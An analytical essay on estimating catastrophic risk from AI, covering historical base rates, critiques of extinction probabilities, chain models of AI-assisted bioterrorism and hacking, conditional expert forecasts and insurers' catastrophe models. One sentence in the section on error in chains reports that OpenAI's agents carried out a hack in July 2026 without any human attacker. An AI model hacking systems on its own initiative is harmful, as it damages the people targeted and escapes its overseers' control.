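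Steinhardt also looked at extinctions of other species. About 34 per cent of mammal species died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with about 4 per cent expected at the usual rate. Outside the islands, the main cause was probably humans, a new and unusually adaptable predator, though a changing climate contributed. AI systems can copy themselves, adapt quickly and learn to coordinate, so Steinhardt adds 10 percentage points for AI to the 5 per cent for the next 25 years. Two thirds of his 15 per cent total therefore comes from an argument about what AI can do, and the rest comes from history.

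The argument that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe because earlier technologies didn't depends on which technologies we count. Counting all of them may ignore the mechanism that makes one dangerous. Suppose that 100 major technologies have arrived and none has caused a catastrophe. If they all had the same chance of causing one, the record is compatible with a chance of up to about 3 per cent each, at 95 per cent confidence. But if only technologies that can replicate themselves are dangerous, and only two of the 100 could, the relevant record is zero out of two, which is compatible with a chance as high as 78 per cent.

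Steinhardt's count also depends on how we assign causes. European ships carried smallpox to the Americas, where it killed a large part of the population. A list organized by immediate cause would classify this as an epidemic, even though the disease reached these people by a new pathway that existed only because of advances in shipbuilding and navigation.

The objection that AI is different is a good reason to discount a base rate when the critic names the mechanism that makes it different and explains why the earlier cases lacked it. Without that explanation, the same objection could dismiss every base rate. Anyone can imagine a system so capable that no past case is comparable, and no evidence about existing systems could count against that claim.

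### Can anyone justify a number?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject probabilities of human extinction from AI as a basis for government action. They don't object to forecasting as research. But they think a government should justify restrictions to the people it restricts, and that a forecaster can justify a probability only with past frequencies, a reliable model, or judgement.

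Past frequencies work well for car insurance, where estimates might vary by 20 per cent depending on the data. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable set of past events for extinction by AI. They think animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Scientists can model asteroid risk reliably because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no similar model for progress in AI or for how governments will handle it.

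The rest of the forecast depends on judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament in which AI experts and *superforecasters* (people with outstanding records of prediction) spent months trying to persuade each other. The median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts gave 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to see on the published chart.

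Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records would not settle who is right. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1 per cent. If the two forecast different sets of events with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it takes about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95 per cent chance of scoring higher under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another rule.

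These figures are so large mainly because the two forecasters are predicting different events. If they forecast the same events, their scores differ only where the true probability is below 1 per cent, so most of the noise cancels and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough under either rule. A tournament restricted to such rare events would need only about 1,000. Tournaments could therefore, in principle, detect forecasters who exaggerate rare risks. But a good record on a thousand unlikely events over the next year would not show that someone can judge the chance of extinction this century.

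Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI is immensely powerful are more likely to study it and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would increase it, as they also claim. The reader added that if policies should be good on balance when the risk is negligible, they should presumably also be good on balance when it is high. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends probability estimates because they let others check who has been right about AI progress. She sees them as a supplement to scenario planning.

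Another reader raised a problem close to the Lucas critique. For an asteroid, we can calculate the risk assuming nobody tries to deflect it, then estimate how much a deflection programme would reduce that risk. AI has no obvious equivalent of this baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A single probability of disaster already includes a guess about those efforts. A government that became less cautious because the probability was low would be repeating the Fort Knox mistake of removing the guards because nobody has robbed the vault.

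### Multiplying the steps

Some researchers try to break the single guess into several smaller ones. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) asks how much an AI system that helps people make viruses would raise the risk of one to five attackers starting an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He multiplies six quantities to get expected deaths a year, separately for biologists with doctorates, other science graduates, and everyone else.

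| Link | Main evidence | Change if AI helps |
|---|---|---|
| People with the relevant education and enough money | Official statistics, scaled up from the United States | None |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | Interviews and surveys; experts disagree | From 1 to 11 per cent for science graduates, with increases for the others |
| Share who would also succeed outside ideal conditions | No direct data | None, because he assumes two effects cancel |
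| Share who would try in a given year | Expert judgement; experts disagree | Doubles, except for biologists with doctorates |
| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | Private conversations with experts | None; about 20 per cent |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | Past natural epidemics | None; about 2.5 million on average |

In Righetti's model, the annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 per cent (90 per cent range 0.02 to 1.4) to 1.0 per cent (0.15 to 13), and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI also helped attackers find more dangerous viruses, expected deaths would be about 50,000 a year. These estimates assume that no safeguards are added.

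In the fourth link, Righetti assumes that more people will try once they expect AI to help them succeed, which is a response in Lucas's sense. Multiplying his central values without that assumption gives an annual risk of about 0.7 per cent, so the assumed response accounts for nearly half of the increase. A model of capabilities alone would leave this response out, but nobody has measured it.

Researchers can test a link in a chain without waiting for a catastrophe. Righetti defined his AI scenario partly as one in which a randomised trial finds that AI raises science graduates' success in the laboratory by ten percentage points. The Active Site trial of mid-2025 models found no increase. But its tasks only resembled those he had in mind, and its confidence interval was just wide enough to include a ten-point rise.

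No deliberate epidemic on this scale has happened, so for the last step of his forecast Righetti estimates deaths from the record of natural epidemics, including the curve that Marani and colleagues fitted. Most of the sources he compares give an average of between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Much of the forecast therefore comes from the part of the fitted tail with the least data. Attackers might choose viruses that are easy to make over those that are deadliest, or they might look for deadly ones, and the natural record can't show which.

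Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own values. Their medians imply a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent a year, close to Righetti's result. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they had already read his reasoning.

Researchers have used the same approach for hacking. A pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), laid out a chain of six steps but estimated the probability of only one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went much further and built nine complete models, from simple email fraud to espionage by states. Each has the form

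expected damage a year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of success at each stage of an attack. For each quantity, an estimator says how it would change if AI could solve a particular hacking test problem. A computer then draws random values from the estimators' ranges many thousands of times to get a distribution for the total.

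Only one of the nine models, for extortion of small and medium-sized businesses, uses human estimates throughout this step. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. For the other models, they used a language model to simulate five experts. Where the two methods could be compared, the simulated experts gave probabilities within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. Human estimates of the total increase could be more than ten times as large as the simulated ones.

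The AI of autumn 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine models and lowered it in the other two. It fell in those two partly because the simulated experts often replaced the original ranges, whose long upper tails raised the average, with narrower and more symmetrical ones. Nobody had given a reason to expect fewer enormous losses. This problem matters for any forecast of extremes, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling the tail separately. They also warn against using their exact numbers for decisions, and note that they did not model how defenders would respond.

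### How errors build up in a chain

Suppose that a chain has five links, and that each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, some cancel, and the product has a comparable range of about 12 times too low to 12 times too high:

3^√5 ≈ 12

If the five errors all have the same cause, such as a general tendency to overrate AI, they don't cancel and the combined error is a factor of 3^5, or 243. If errors of this size are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean of the product is about three times the product of the five medians. The mean is the relevant figure for expected deaths. The ranges from Righetti's reviewers widen in the same way, from about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people to two for the risk of an epidemic and three for expected deaths.

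Multiplying the chances of each step can also give the wrong answer even when every estimate is right. If half of all groups have a 90 per cent chance at each of five steps and the other half have a 10 per cent chance, the average at each step is 50 per cent. Multiplying those averages gives a 3 per cent chance of completing all five steps. The true figure is 30 per cent, because the groups that pass the early steps are mostly the capable ones. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking for the chance of each step given success at the one before, and Righetti reduces it by separating people according to their training. Neither method removes it completely, since people with the same degree still differ in ability.

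A chain with too many steps can therefore make a disaster look almost impossible, while leaving out a necessary step makes it look more likely than it is. Even a perfect chain covers only one route to disaster. The models of Murray and colleagues start with the number of human attackers who want to do harm. The hack that OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026 had no such attackers, so a forecaster who started by counting them would have predicted no damage.

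### Conditional forecasts

A forecaster can ask experts how the final risk would change if AI passed a certain test, without specifying every link in the chain. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, put such questions to 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They asked about the risk of any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, which covers more routes than Righetti's chain but sets a higher threshold.

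In the Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving practical laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but a summary of the study reports that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

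Someone who held both median views could not have thought the condition more than 20 per cent likely, because 20 per cent of 1.5 is 0.3. Taken literally, those views imply that the o3 result should have multiplied that person's estimate by five. But experts who misjudged how soon AI would pass the test may also have misjudged what passing it would mean. The Active Site trial, which used models from about the same period, gives some reason to think they did. A conditional forecast is useful because it records in advance what someone thought a result would imply, so we can see whether they later change their mind.

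The median expert also put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, and at 0.4 per cent if companies and governments then added safeguards. These included protection against people tricking the models into helping, and compulsory screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. The difference between the two forecasts may partly reflect precautions other than these safeguards, because governments that require screening would probably take other precautions too, and experts may have counted their effects.

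Even very uncertain estimates can settle some decisions. Righetti values the added deaths in his main scenario at about $100 billion a year, with a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion. A screening programme that costs $1 billion a year and prevents a tenth of this harm would at least break even across the entire range. A restriction that costs $200 billion a year would lose money on the central estimate even if it prevented all of the harm, but could be well worth its cost at the upper end.

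*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* similarly argues for precautions against extinction if there is even a 1 per cent chance that, within a decade, people will develop a technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive. Someone who accepts this argument has to judge only whether the chance reaches that threshold, and doesn't have to choose between 3 and 12 per cent. The argument is most convincing for measures that impose little burden. For more burdensome ones, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that much depends on a probability nobody can yet defend well.

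### How insurers changed their models

Insurers faced a milder version of this problem when Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992. Many had set their prices from past losses, but few severe storms had hit the state in the preceding decades, while a great many people had moved to its coast. Past losses were therefore a poor guide to the storms that could come and how much property they could damage. Andrew cost insurers about $15 billion, and around a dozen of them failed.

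Afterwards the industry turned to *catastrophe models*, which a few firms had begun to develop in the 1980s. Such a model simulates thousands of years of storms, calculates the wind at each insured address, converts wind into damage for each type of building, and adds up the claims to produce an exceedance curve for losses. History is still essential. Modellers use past storms to estimate how often hurricanes occur and where they go, and past claims to estimate how much damage wind does to buildings, but they take the properties from a current list. If the number of houses on a stretch of coast doubles, they can update the list without changing the simulated storms.

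This precedent supports separating the parts of a forecast, but it gives little reason to trust the result when the forecast is about AI. The physics of wind is well understood and doesn't change when insurers publish a forecast. Nearly 300 hurricanes have struck the United States since 1851, and a single storm can produce hundreds of thousands of insurance claims to check a model against. Asteroid forecasts have similar advantages. Forecasters of AI-enabled epidemics have no past attacks on that scale to learn from, and rely mainly on tests of AI systems and small laboratory studies.

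Insurers' catastrophe models have missed some of the ways disasters cause losses. When Hurricane Katrina broke the levees around New Orleans in 2005, the flooding caused heavy losses that the models of the time had largely left out. The firms that build these models began to model terrorism after September 2001. They could calculate what a bomb of a given size would do to a building, but they had to rely largely on expert judgement to estimate how often attacks would happen. The frequency of AI catastrophes is similarly uncertain, and so is much of the damage they would cause.

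### Combining the estimates

The historical record is therefore best used to estimate one part of the total risk. A forecaster can take the rate for old pathways from the record, adjust it where there is evidence that AI has changed them, and add an explicit model for each new pathway, as in the formula of the previous section. The total should include each possible event only once. For example, if AI advice makes an ordinary war more likely to escalate, the adjustment to the war rate covers that risk, and adding it again as a new pathway would count the same deaths twice.

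The forecaster also needs to allow for routes that nobody has listed. An "anything else" category completes the list but doesn't supply a probability. One starting point is a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during the Second World War. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If investigators sorted 40 serious AI incidents by route and found six routes that had each occurred only once, the chance that the next incident would take a new route would be about 6/40, or 15 per cent.

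That estimate assumes that future incidents come from the same process as past ones, which is doubtful when AI systems change every few months. It also counts incidents equally, although the unlisted routes might be much more or much less deadly than the familiar ones. The estimate can show that a list is badly incomplete, but how much to allow for mass death remains a judgement.

Stating the allowance separately at least shows how much depends on it. Take Steinhardt's 5 per cent for an event that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years, and suppose that AI leaves the old pathways unchanged. Add an invented 4 per cent for listed new pathways and 2 per cent for unlisted ones. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one such event is

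1 − 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 ≈ 10.6 per cent

Lowering the allowance to 0.5 per cent gives 9.3 per cent, and raising it to 8 per cent gives 16.1 per cent. A critic who thinks 8 per cent is absurd can replace it and keep the historical rate. New evidence about laboratory work would change the 4 per cent but not the allowance.
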